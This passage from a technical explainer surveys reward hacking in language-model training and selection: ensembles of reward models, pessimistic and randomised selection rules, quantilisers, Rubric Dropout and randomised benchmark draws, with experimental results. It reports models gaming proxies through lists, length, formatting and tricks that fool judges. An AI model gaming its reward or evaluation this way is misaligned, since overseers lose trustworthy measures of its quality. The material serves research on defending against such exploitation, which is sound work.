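| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
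| Bad, fools one scorer | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Bad, fools three scorers | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 3.6 | 6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Bad, fools all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Very good, one harsh scorer | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |

When the scores of five scorers are averaged, a single scorer can put a bad response above the sound one by overrating it enough. Taking the median prevents this unless at least three scorers overrate the response, and taking the minimum prevents it unless all five do. If the combined score is the mean minus the standard deviation, a response that gets the same undeserved bonus from fewer than half of the scorers ends up with a lower score, because the bonus raises the standard deviation more than the mean.

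The last row shows a drawback of cautious scoring. Four scorers rate this response above the sound one, but the two most cautious rules reject it because of a single harsh scorer.

Averaging can even make rare, large errors more harmful. In the earlier example, a scorer malfunctioned on one response in 1,000 and added at least 100 points. If five such scorers malfunction independently, about one response in 200 has an inflated mean. A pool of 100 responses then contains at least one with an inflated score about 39% of the time, compared with 10% for a single scorer. The median is inflated on only about one response in 100 million.

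All these rules need scores on a common scale. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in score, two equally accurate models can give the same response very different scores. The minimum would then come from whichever model tends to give lower scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

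### How correlation limits an ensemble

Suppose each scorer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two scorers have correlation r. The error in the mean of K scorers then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term. When r is 0.5, five scorers leave 60% of the original variance, and no number of scorers can reduce it below 50%.

In the earlier example with normal errors, the top-scoring of 100 responses had an average true quality of 1.77 with one scorer and 2.51 with a perfect scorer. Five scorers with independent errors would raise the 1.77 to 2.29. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five scorers would raise it to only 1.98, and an unlimited number to only 2.05.

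Real judges seem to be at least this correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that averaging four judges reduced the error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. If the four were equally noisy, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.56. This may be an overestimate because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. When that judge misrates a response, all four appear to make the same mistake.

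### What the 2023 experiments found

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models and an ensemble of five proxy reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the preference pairs, and in one version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The five proxy models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

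The main tests used proxies with 44 million parameters to select from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Combining the five scores raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold score never fell when the scores were combined by taking their minimum or by subtracting half of their variance from their mean. With the plain mean, the gold score eventually fell when the labels were noisy.

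Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced the fall in gold score but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent the fall entirely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score the language model reached.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and came to a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. A "pretrain ensemble" combined reward models from five different pretraining runs, while a "finetune ensemble" combined five from the same pretraining run.

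All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But given 16 responses to the same prompt, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Models from the same run were more likely to overrate each other's top-scoring responses, and this was still true of larger models. Pretraining appears to fix much of how a model represents text, so changing the seed in the final training stage can't remove a flaw that the ensemble's members already share.

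When the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, the pretrain ensemble's choices beat the original model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which could share the ensembles' mistakes. A separate AI judge also rated the pretrain ensemble's summaries best, but found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on conversations.

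Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found, perhaps because Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 responses and added no false labels. With fewer responses to choose from, an error in one scorer has fewer chances to decide the winner.

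Some errors survived even in the pretrain ensembles. During reinforcement learning, the share of conversational answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence copied from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

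The preference data explain only some of this. People had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both tendencies. But lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the data don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

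### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges all give a response a score of 6. The response may deserve a 6, or it may deserve a 0 and have fooled all of them by the same amount. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can determine which is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by writing each score as

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{shared error} + \text{individual error}$$

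The judges' scores cannot distinguish quality from shared error, because moving any amount from one to the other leaves every score unchanged. Disagreement between judges depends only on their individual errors, which averaging already reduces. The shared error stays in the mean, where an optimiser can exploit it. Judges can therefore disagree widely and still have a reliable mean, or agree closely on a response they all overrate. This helps to explain why disagreement was a weak sign of error in Gleave and Irving's active-selection experiments.

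A developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact answer checker or human experts, to find an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures with independent errors. Subtracting each measure from the judges' scores gives two sets of estimated errors, and taking the covariance between the sets cancels out the measures' own noise. Independent measures are hard to find in practice. The researchers compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

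They also link the error of the mean to the amount of search. If v is its variance, the errors are normal, and an optimiser chooses among N responses, the expected loss in quality compared with the best of those responses is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

If r is 0.5, replacing one judge with infinitely many would reduce this bound by 29%. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 would cancel that reduction exactly, because it doubles ln N. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. A similar bound holds for other light-tailed errors, but not for the heavy-tailed ones described earlier.

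In a test on 120 school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab compared all 31 possible panels of one to five judges. Each panel chose from 32 answers per problem, written by a model with only 360 million parameters. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the mean of its judges' scores, it chose correctly on 10% of problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. No other rule for combining scores was reliably better than the mean, but with so few problems, only a large difference would have been clear.

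Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more encouraging result. As more reward models are averaged, the true reward of a language model trained on the average approaches what training on the true reward would achieve. The bound on the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of reward models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose average is the true reward. Repeated training runs on one dataset could be independent, since each uses a fresh random seed, but their average depends on the dataset and training method and may differ from the true reward. If every run adds a bonus for lists, the ensemble converges on a reward that includes the bonus. The researchers leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

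### Caution with a single reward model

Ensembles also take extra memory and computing power to train and run, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. The paper looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. Other researchers have since built caution into the selection rule itself.

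Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses, ε, which is the square root of its mean squared error. Best-of-N doesn't return ordinary responses, so its average error can be much larger. How much larger depends on the chi-squared divergence between the new distribution P and the original Q:

$$1+\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \qquad\quad \text{average error under } P \le \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

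The first expression averages how many times more likely each response has become, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If every response in the new distribution is 100 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is only about 4.6, but the chi-squared divergence is 99. For best-of-N without ties, 1 + χ² equals N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The average error can therefore be up to about 7 times ε at N = 100 and about 71 times ε at N = 10,000.

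Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, limits this divergence. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The language model writes N responses, and the reward model scores each one.
2. Each response gets a weight of zero if its score s is below a cut-off c, and a weight of (s − c)/β otherwise. The cut-off makes the weights average one over the language model's ordinary output, and a larger β means more caution.
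3. The algorithm accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, and returns an accepted one.

A high score still helps, but the benefit grows only linearly, so one extreme score can't dominate the selection as it does in best-of-N. Beyond a certain N, extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed distribution. The researchers prove that performance therefore doesn't deteriorate, even as N grows without limit.

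They also prove that, with a suitable β, the algorithm achieves the best guarantee possible for a method that can only sample and score. Let C be the value of 1 + χ² for the ideal policy, the one that the developer would like to match. For any such method, there is a case in which the loss of true reward is at least

$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

If the ideal policy draws evenly from the best 1% of responses, C is 100. With ε at 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the unavoidable loss in the worst case is 0.25. The loss can be this large because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about the best responses. For example, an error of 1 on the best 1% of responses and none elsewhere gives an ε of 0.1.

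In tests on school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method rose and levelled off. In several cases, the pessimistic method also beat best-of-N's highest accuracy. But it can limit quality when the reward model is good. If a perfect scorer gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a β of 0.02 sets the cut-off at 0.8, and the average quality can't exceed 0.93, however many responses the model writes. Best-of-14 matches that average, and best-of-100 reaches 0.99.

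### Adjusting caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the amount of caution from prompt to prompt. The method rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the highest scores cluster near 1. The paper calls such a cluster a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

The measure is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest and k set to about √N, it is

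$$\hat\kappa = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{1-s_{k+1}}{1-s_i}$$

For example, with k at 2, top scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 give a value of 1.04, while 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 give 0.04. The method turns this into a setting α and draws one response at random using the weights below:

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0} \qquad\quad \text{weight} = \left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{s}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

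Here κ₀ is typically the median value across prompts, and λ controls how strongly scores affect the weights. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2, they grow linearly with the score. With λ at 0.1, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.8 times as likely under linear weights. The method therefore favours high scores most strongly when they are rare, and least strongly when many responses score close to the maximum.

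Hsu and colleagues support this with upper bounds on the loss under each rule, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller loss. Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They tested three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models on maths and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often became less accurate at large N, and the straight-line rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the straight-line rule, without the later decline seen in best-of-N and soft best-of-N.

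The comparison may understate how well a straight-line rule can perform. At α = 2, the weight is 1 + s/λ, which has no cut-off to exclude low-scoring responses. With a perfect scorer and evenly spread scores, this rule could never achieve an average score above 0.67, even with λ close to zero. A rule with an adjustable cut-off, like the one Huang and colleagues use, can favour high-scoring responses much more strongly.

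The method also estimates risk without checking whether high-scoring responses are good. If many responses score near the top, the reward model may be overrating them, or the question may be easy and most answers right. Gui and colleagues' tail excess can help distinguish these cases because it checks the top responses against correct answers, but they note that a method based on scores alone can work where no such answers exist. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples and misleading when the scores form several separate clusters.

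### Penalising unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticise the earlier pessimistic method, which Block also worked on, for treating all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method estimates how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model and lowers the response's score accordingly.

A reward model converts text into a long list of internal numbers before it produces a score. The researchers train a small second network to predict these numbers, using ordinary responses from the language model. The network should predict well for familiar responses and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its prediction error serves as a warning. The rule picks the response with the highest value of

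$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

Training the second network requires prompts but no human labels. Larger versions of it predicted the internal numbers more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they could also predict the numbers for unfamiliar responses.

The researchers trained the network on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it there and on two harder benchmarks. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote N responses per question, with N up to 512. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

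| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the score with the penalty worked best and removed most of the decline. On the harder benchmarks, ignoring the score and picking the most familiar response worked better, because the reward model was so unreliable there that even its penalised score did harm. These two results therefore reflect the weakness of this reward model more than the value of subtracting a penalty from a useful score.

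Part of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer on a marked line. In one example, a long, incorrect response without this line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct response with the line from 976th to first. Ordinary responses usually follow the required format, so the network may partly be detecting responses that don't.

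A penalty for unfamiliarity offers little protection against shortcuts that are already common in the language model's output, such as unnecessary lists, because the network was trained on many examples of them. It also lowers the scores of correct solutions that take an unusual approach, even though developers often sample hundreds of responses in the hope of finding such solutions.

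## Does selecting at random prevent exploitation?

An optimiser can exploit a fixed selection rule because the rule does the same thing every time. Cautious scoring doesn't change this, since the rule still selects the response with the highest adjusted score. Developers can instead randomise which of several high-scoring responses the rule returns, which criteria count towards a score, or which questions appear in a test. Some voting rules, such as maximal lotteries, also choose at random, but they do so to deal with disagreement between voters.

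Random criteria and questions make the rule harder to prepare for, but choosing randomly among good responses works mainly by limiting how strongly the rule selects.

### Drawing from the top 1%

A quantiliser ranks the options in a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting possible actions by how likely a person is to take them, which would make the quantiliser a compromise between imitating people and maximising the score. For a language model, the trusted distribution could be the model's ordinary output.

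The quantiliser makes each response in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as before and never returns the rest. If D is the trusted distribution, Q is the quantiliser's, and h(y) is the harm from response y, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_y D(y)\,h(y)$$

A quantiliser draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of ordinary responses, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing from all of them. If one ordinary response in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser that draws from the top 1% returns a disastrous response at most one time in 100, even if the reward model gives every disastrous response its highest scores.

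Best-of-N has the same kind of guarantee. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Best-of-N can return a disastrous response only if at least one of the N samples is disastrous, so if each has probability p,

$$P(\text{winner is disastrous}) \;\le\; N p$$

Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case factor as drawing at random from the top 1%, although it always returns the highest-scoring sample. In both methods, the protection comes from limiting how much more likely a response can become, not from choosing at random.

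Random selection becomes useful when the pool is large. Picking at random from the top k of N samples has a worst-case factor of N/k, so a developer can draw 10,000 responses, choose randomly from the best 100, and keep the factor at 100. In the earlier example of a scorer that malfunctions on one response in 1,000, this would give an average true quality of about 2.43, compared with 0.00 for taking the single best of 10,000. Taking the single best of just 100 responses would give 2.27, so the random draw adds little for 100 times as many samples.

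### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what the guarantee requires. He writes true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden term, which covers everything that the proxy leaves out. Suppose the hidden term is never positive, so the proxy can overestimate performance but not underestimate it. If the hidden loss averages at most k under the trusted distribution, then

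$$\text{true performance} \;\ge\; \text{quantiliser's average proxy score} - \frac{k}{q}$$

Taylor proved that, if this is all the developer knows about the hidden losses, a quantiliser with a suitable q always gives the best possible guarantee.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose 99% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the top-scoring 1% have a hidden loss of 99. The average hidden term is zero, so the trusted distribution looks safe, but a quantiliser that draws from the top 1% loses 99 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but losses are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or taking the highest-scoring action, never from anything in between.

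He also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. One proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the optimiser parked it on a hill without reaching the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

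The quantilisers beat the optimiser on all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied in theory. This may be partly because they had too few examples, since the top 10% of the 380 pinball games is only 38. The guarantee also assumes that the quantiliser samples exactly from the right distribution, but Carey's neural networks only approximated it.

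MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the worst-case factors multiply. A quantiliser that draws from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10 billion times as likely. If harm depends on the whole sequence, the developer needs to rank complete plans or responses, not individual steps.

### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

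Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to

$$e^{\lambda s}$$

where s is the proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely as before, or about 20 times when λ is 3, however many samples the developer draws.

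Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which randomises the number of samples. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. Using u again for a response's position in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1, the winner's position has density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

This density is highest at the top of the ranking, where it equals 1 + μ. With an average of 100 samples, Best-of-Poisson therefore has the same worst-case factor as best-of-100. The average position of its winner (the 99th percentile) and its KL divergence (3.6 nats) are almost the same too.

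Best-of-Poisson is useful because it closely approximates the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence that RLHF aims for. When proxy scores are evenly spread, it needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the optimum to reach the same average score. A developer can adjust μ smoothly to try different amounts of optimisation without retraining the model, but the method is no safer than best-of-N at the same strength.

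HedgeTune chooses the setting (N, λ or μ) for any of these methods. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores, and a developer could get the gold scores once from an expensive judge. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a rank, then looks for the setting at which slightly more optimisation would neither raise nor lower the expected gold score. For soft best-of-N, this is roughly the point at which higher proxy scores no longer go with higher gold scores among the selected responses. HedgeTune assumes that the gold score has only one peak, which, as noted earlier, isn't always true.

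An invented example separates the benefit of tuning from the benefit of randomness. Suppose a response's true quality equals its position in the proxy ranking up to 0.95, then falls steadily to 0 over the top 5%.

| Selection rule | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.48 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-6, the best choice of N | 0.72 |
| Soft best-of-N with a very large pool and the best λ | 0.70 |
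| Random draw from the top 22%, the best choice of q | 0.78 |

Best-of-100 performs worse than no selection, but all three tuned rules avoid this. Best-of-6 avoids it without a random choice at the end, and slightly outperforms soft best-of-N. The random draw performs best here because it excludes the weaker responses without giving extra weight to the faulty top 5%.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the gold score except in the top 5%, where it reversed the order. Once N reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-N had an expected gold score about 10% higher than best-of-N. This compares the two methods at the same N, but a developer with the gold scores needed to tune λ could also use them to choose a smaller N.

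A second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on preferences from a gold reward model, to select from up to 12,600 responses per prompt. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak gold score without the later decline, but limiting N also prevented the decline. When a proxy contradicted the gold score throughout, the best λ was 0, which ignores the proxy.

### A test on simulated robots

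*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted each sequence's result and scored it, half for safety and half for task progress. The robot carried out the chosen sequence, and the process repeated.

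The researchers added one of three errors to the simulator: noise in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, with four settings of β, which plays the same role as λ. The table gives the share of runs that the robot completed without breaking a safety rule, then the share in which it broke one.

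| Simulator error | Best-of-75 | Soft selection from 75 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |

Without any selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. Best-of-75 therefore helped on average, even with a faulty simulator, though on some tasks it did worse than a smaller N. Soft selection improved results modestly, but no single β was best on both measures for every type of error, so a developer who doesn't know how the scorer is wrong can't tell which β to use.

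The evidence for even a modest improvement is limited. With 600 runs per setting, each completion rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance could produce much of a 4-point gain. The settings in the table were also chosen from four after the results were in, so the winner's curse could have inflated the gain.

Soft selection with either arm error produced more safe completions than best-of-75 with a perfect simulator (49.8%), so avoiding the simulator's errors can't fully explain the improvement. Softer selection may also help because the score covers only the next five control steps, and the movement that scores highest over those steps isn't always best for the whole task.

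### Scoring a random selection of criteria

The medical training run described at the start used a fixed rubric, and its gold score fell after about step 240 while the training judge's score kept rising. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues developed Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the judge marks each one on every criterion.
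2. The algorithm drops a random share f of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
3. It calculates every response's reward from the remaining criteria and uses these rewards to update the model.
4. At the next step, it makes a new selection.

GRPO, the training algorithm, compares all 16 responses with each other, so they must be scored on the same criteria. The judge marks the full rubric in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judging. The final evaluation uses every criterion.

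The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 on questions from separate benchmarks.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
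| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it. The largest gain was 7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions. With half the criteria dropped, that model's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the gold judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% with dropout.

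Dropout also made little difference to the best score reached during training. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. A developer with a gold judge could stop near the peak and do almost as well without dropout, so the method is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. Dropout's advantage persisted in runs extended to two full passes through the training data, so it wasn't merely delaying the same collapse by a few hundred steps.

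On medical questions, every rubric dropout rate from 20% to 50% gave a higher late score than no dropout, but a rate of 60% lowered it to 27.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that at 60% the remaining criteria cover too little of what makes an answer good. They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which responses to a prompt differ most, which led to an even lower late score of 27.0. That weighting may have put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

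Most of these results come from a single training run, and scores varied between runs in the only setting that was repeated. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both with half the criteria dropped, had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The first is 3 points above the run without dropout, and the second is no better than that run. The smaller medical gains could therefore be due to chance, while the 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

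### Why does random scoring help if the average reward stays the same?

The earlier rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one of which is "well-organized". A tidy summary earns a fifth of the marks under the full rubric. If the algorithm drops two criteria at random, this one remains 60% of the time and is then worth a third of the marks, so the summary still earns a fifth on average.

Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\delta_k$ be how far a response is ahead of its group's average on criterion k, and $w_k$ the criterion's weight. If the algorithm drops each criterion independently with probability f, the response's total lead, before any rescaling, has

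$$\text{average} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\quad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

The factor 1 − f is the same for every response, so GRPO removes it when it rescales the rewards within each group. Dropout therefore leaves the training target unchanged on average but adds noise.

Dropping criteria at random adds much more noise to some responses' rewards than to others'. Suppose one response leads its group by a full mark on a single criterion, while another leads by a fifth of a mark on each of five criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability 0.5, both responses have an average lead of 0.5. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 0.22. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than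 it slows the learning of a broad improvement.

The researchers offer this as intuition rather than an established explanation. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which depends on the criteria that remain, so the exact result doesn't carry over to the final update. If the intuition is right, a template of headers and lists that satisfies many criteria at once would behave like the second response and get little extra noise. This may be one reason the gold score continued to fall.

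### When a rubric repeats itself

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another criterion asks for the same thing. One medical rubric of 16 criteria asked in three different ways for a statement that a childhood elbow injury becomes rarer after the age of five. If the algorithm drops each criterion independently with probability f, a requirement stated r times disappears completely with probability

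$$f^{\,r}$$

If half the criteria are dropped at random and the requirement appears in three versions, the chance that all three are dropped is 0.5³, or 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of steps, at least one version remains, and a response that satisfies it still earns marks.

Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops or keeps each group as a whole, so a requirement repeated across similar criteria disappears 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria automatically by comparing their text, and limited the size of each group so that criteria on the same broad topic wouldn't all disappear together.

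At a dropout rate of about 50%, block dropout had a higher late gold score than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The consistency is encouraging, but every gain is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between the two runs of independent dropout for the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The largest gain, for the same model and subject, also depends on the researchers' choice to compare the later run of each method. Block dropout led 25.9 to 23.1 in those runs but trailed 25.1 to 26.2 in the earlier ones.

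### Drawing the test after developers have prepared

The same idea can protect a benchmark from developers who train for particular tests. Suppose an organiser has 100 tests and uses ten of them to rank models. Without preparation, a developer's model would score 50% on each test, but the developer can prepare it for up to ten tests, raising its score on those to 100%.

If the organiser announces the ten tests in advance, the developer prepares for those ten and scores 100%. If the organiser draws them at random after the developer has finished, the developer will have prepared for only one of the ten on average, and the expected score is 55%. The chance that the developer prepared for three or more of them is about 6%.

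A random draw of ten tests gives the same expected score as using all 100, since the developer has prepared for a tenth of them either way. The organiser therefore gets the protection of a large pool while running only a tenth of the tests. However, a ranking based on ten tests is much noisier than one based on 100, and a noisy ranking helps developers who enter several copies of a model. The organiser can reduce the noise by drawing more tests and giving every model the same ones.

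The pool also runs out if the organiser publishes the tests after each round. With ten new tests per round, developers would know all 100 after ten rounds. Hiding the questions slows this down, but published scores can still reveal the answers. Noisy holdouts such as the Shaky Ladder address this problem.

Arena comes close to drawing its questions after a model is trained, because users write new prompts every day. The experiment by Singh and colleagues showed that developers can still prepare by training on old Arena prompts. Drawing new questions protects against memorising specific ones, but a model can still learn the style that a particular group of voters or an AI judge prefers.

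### Errors that a random draw can't avoid

Random selection helps little when many high-scoring candidates share the same error. If 5% of a model's ordinary responses contain a shortcut and the reward model ranks them all at the top, a quantiliser that draws from the top 5% always returns a response with the shortcut. Drawing from the top 10% would still return one half the time.

Khattar and colleagues found errors of this kind in their robot simulations. They tested a rule that first rejected every movement with a predicted safety violation. They then counted the decisions in which the rule chose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With noisy positions, this count rose from 95 when the rule considered five candidates to 161 when it considered 75. The researchers point out that no rule based only on the simulator's predictions can filter these movements out. Softer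 selection may still choose them less often.

A draw that somebody can predict offers no more protection than a fixed rule. Rubric Dropout calculates its selection from the prompt's ID and the training step. This is safe in ordinary training because the model has no access to the calculation, but a benchmark organiser who used a similar formula would let developers work out the questions in advance. Repeated entries can also defeat the draw. If a developer in the example above could enter 20 times, with ten newly drawn tests each time, the chance of getting three or more prepared tests in at least one entry would rise from 6% to about 71%.

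Some cheats work on every item, so drawing items at random doesn't stop them. The null model described earlier beat real models by giving the same answer to every question. Dropping criteria at random would be equally ineffective against a response that gets the judge to mark every criterion as met.

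## Is there a way of combining preferences that cannot be manipulated?

A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, whatever everybody else reports. A majority vote between two candidates has this property, because a vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate. With three or more candidates, a rule that picks one winner without using chance can be strategyproof only if it always picks one particular voter's favourite or if the preferences voters can have are limited.

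### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

In the earlier example, 55 voters rank three models in the order B, A, C and 45 rank them A, C, B, so the Borda count puts A first by 145 points to B's 110. But 36 of the 55 can make their favourite, B, win by falsely ranking A last, which lowers A's score to 109.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that no change of formula can fully solve this problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers any voting rule that meets three conditions:

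1. Voters may submit any ranking of the candidates.
2. The rule always returns one winner and makes no use of chance.
3. At least three of the candidates can win, depending on the rankings.

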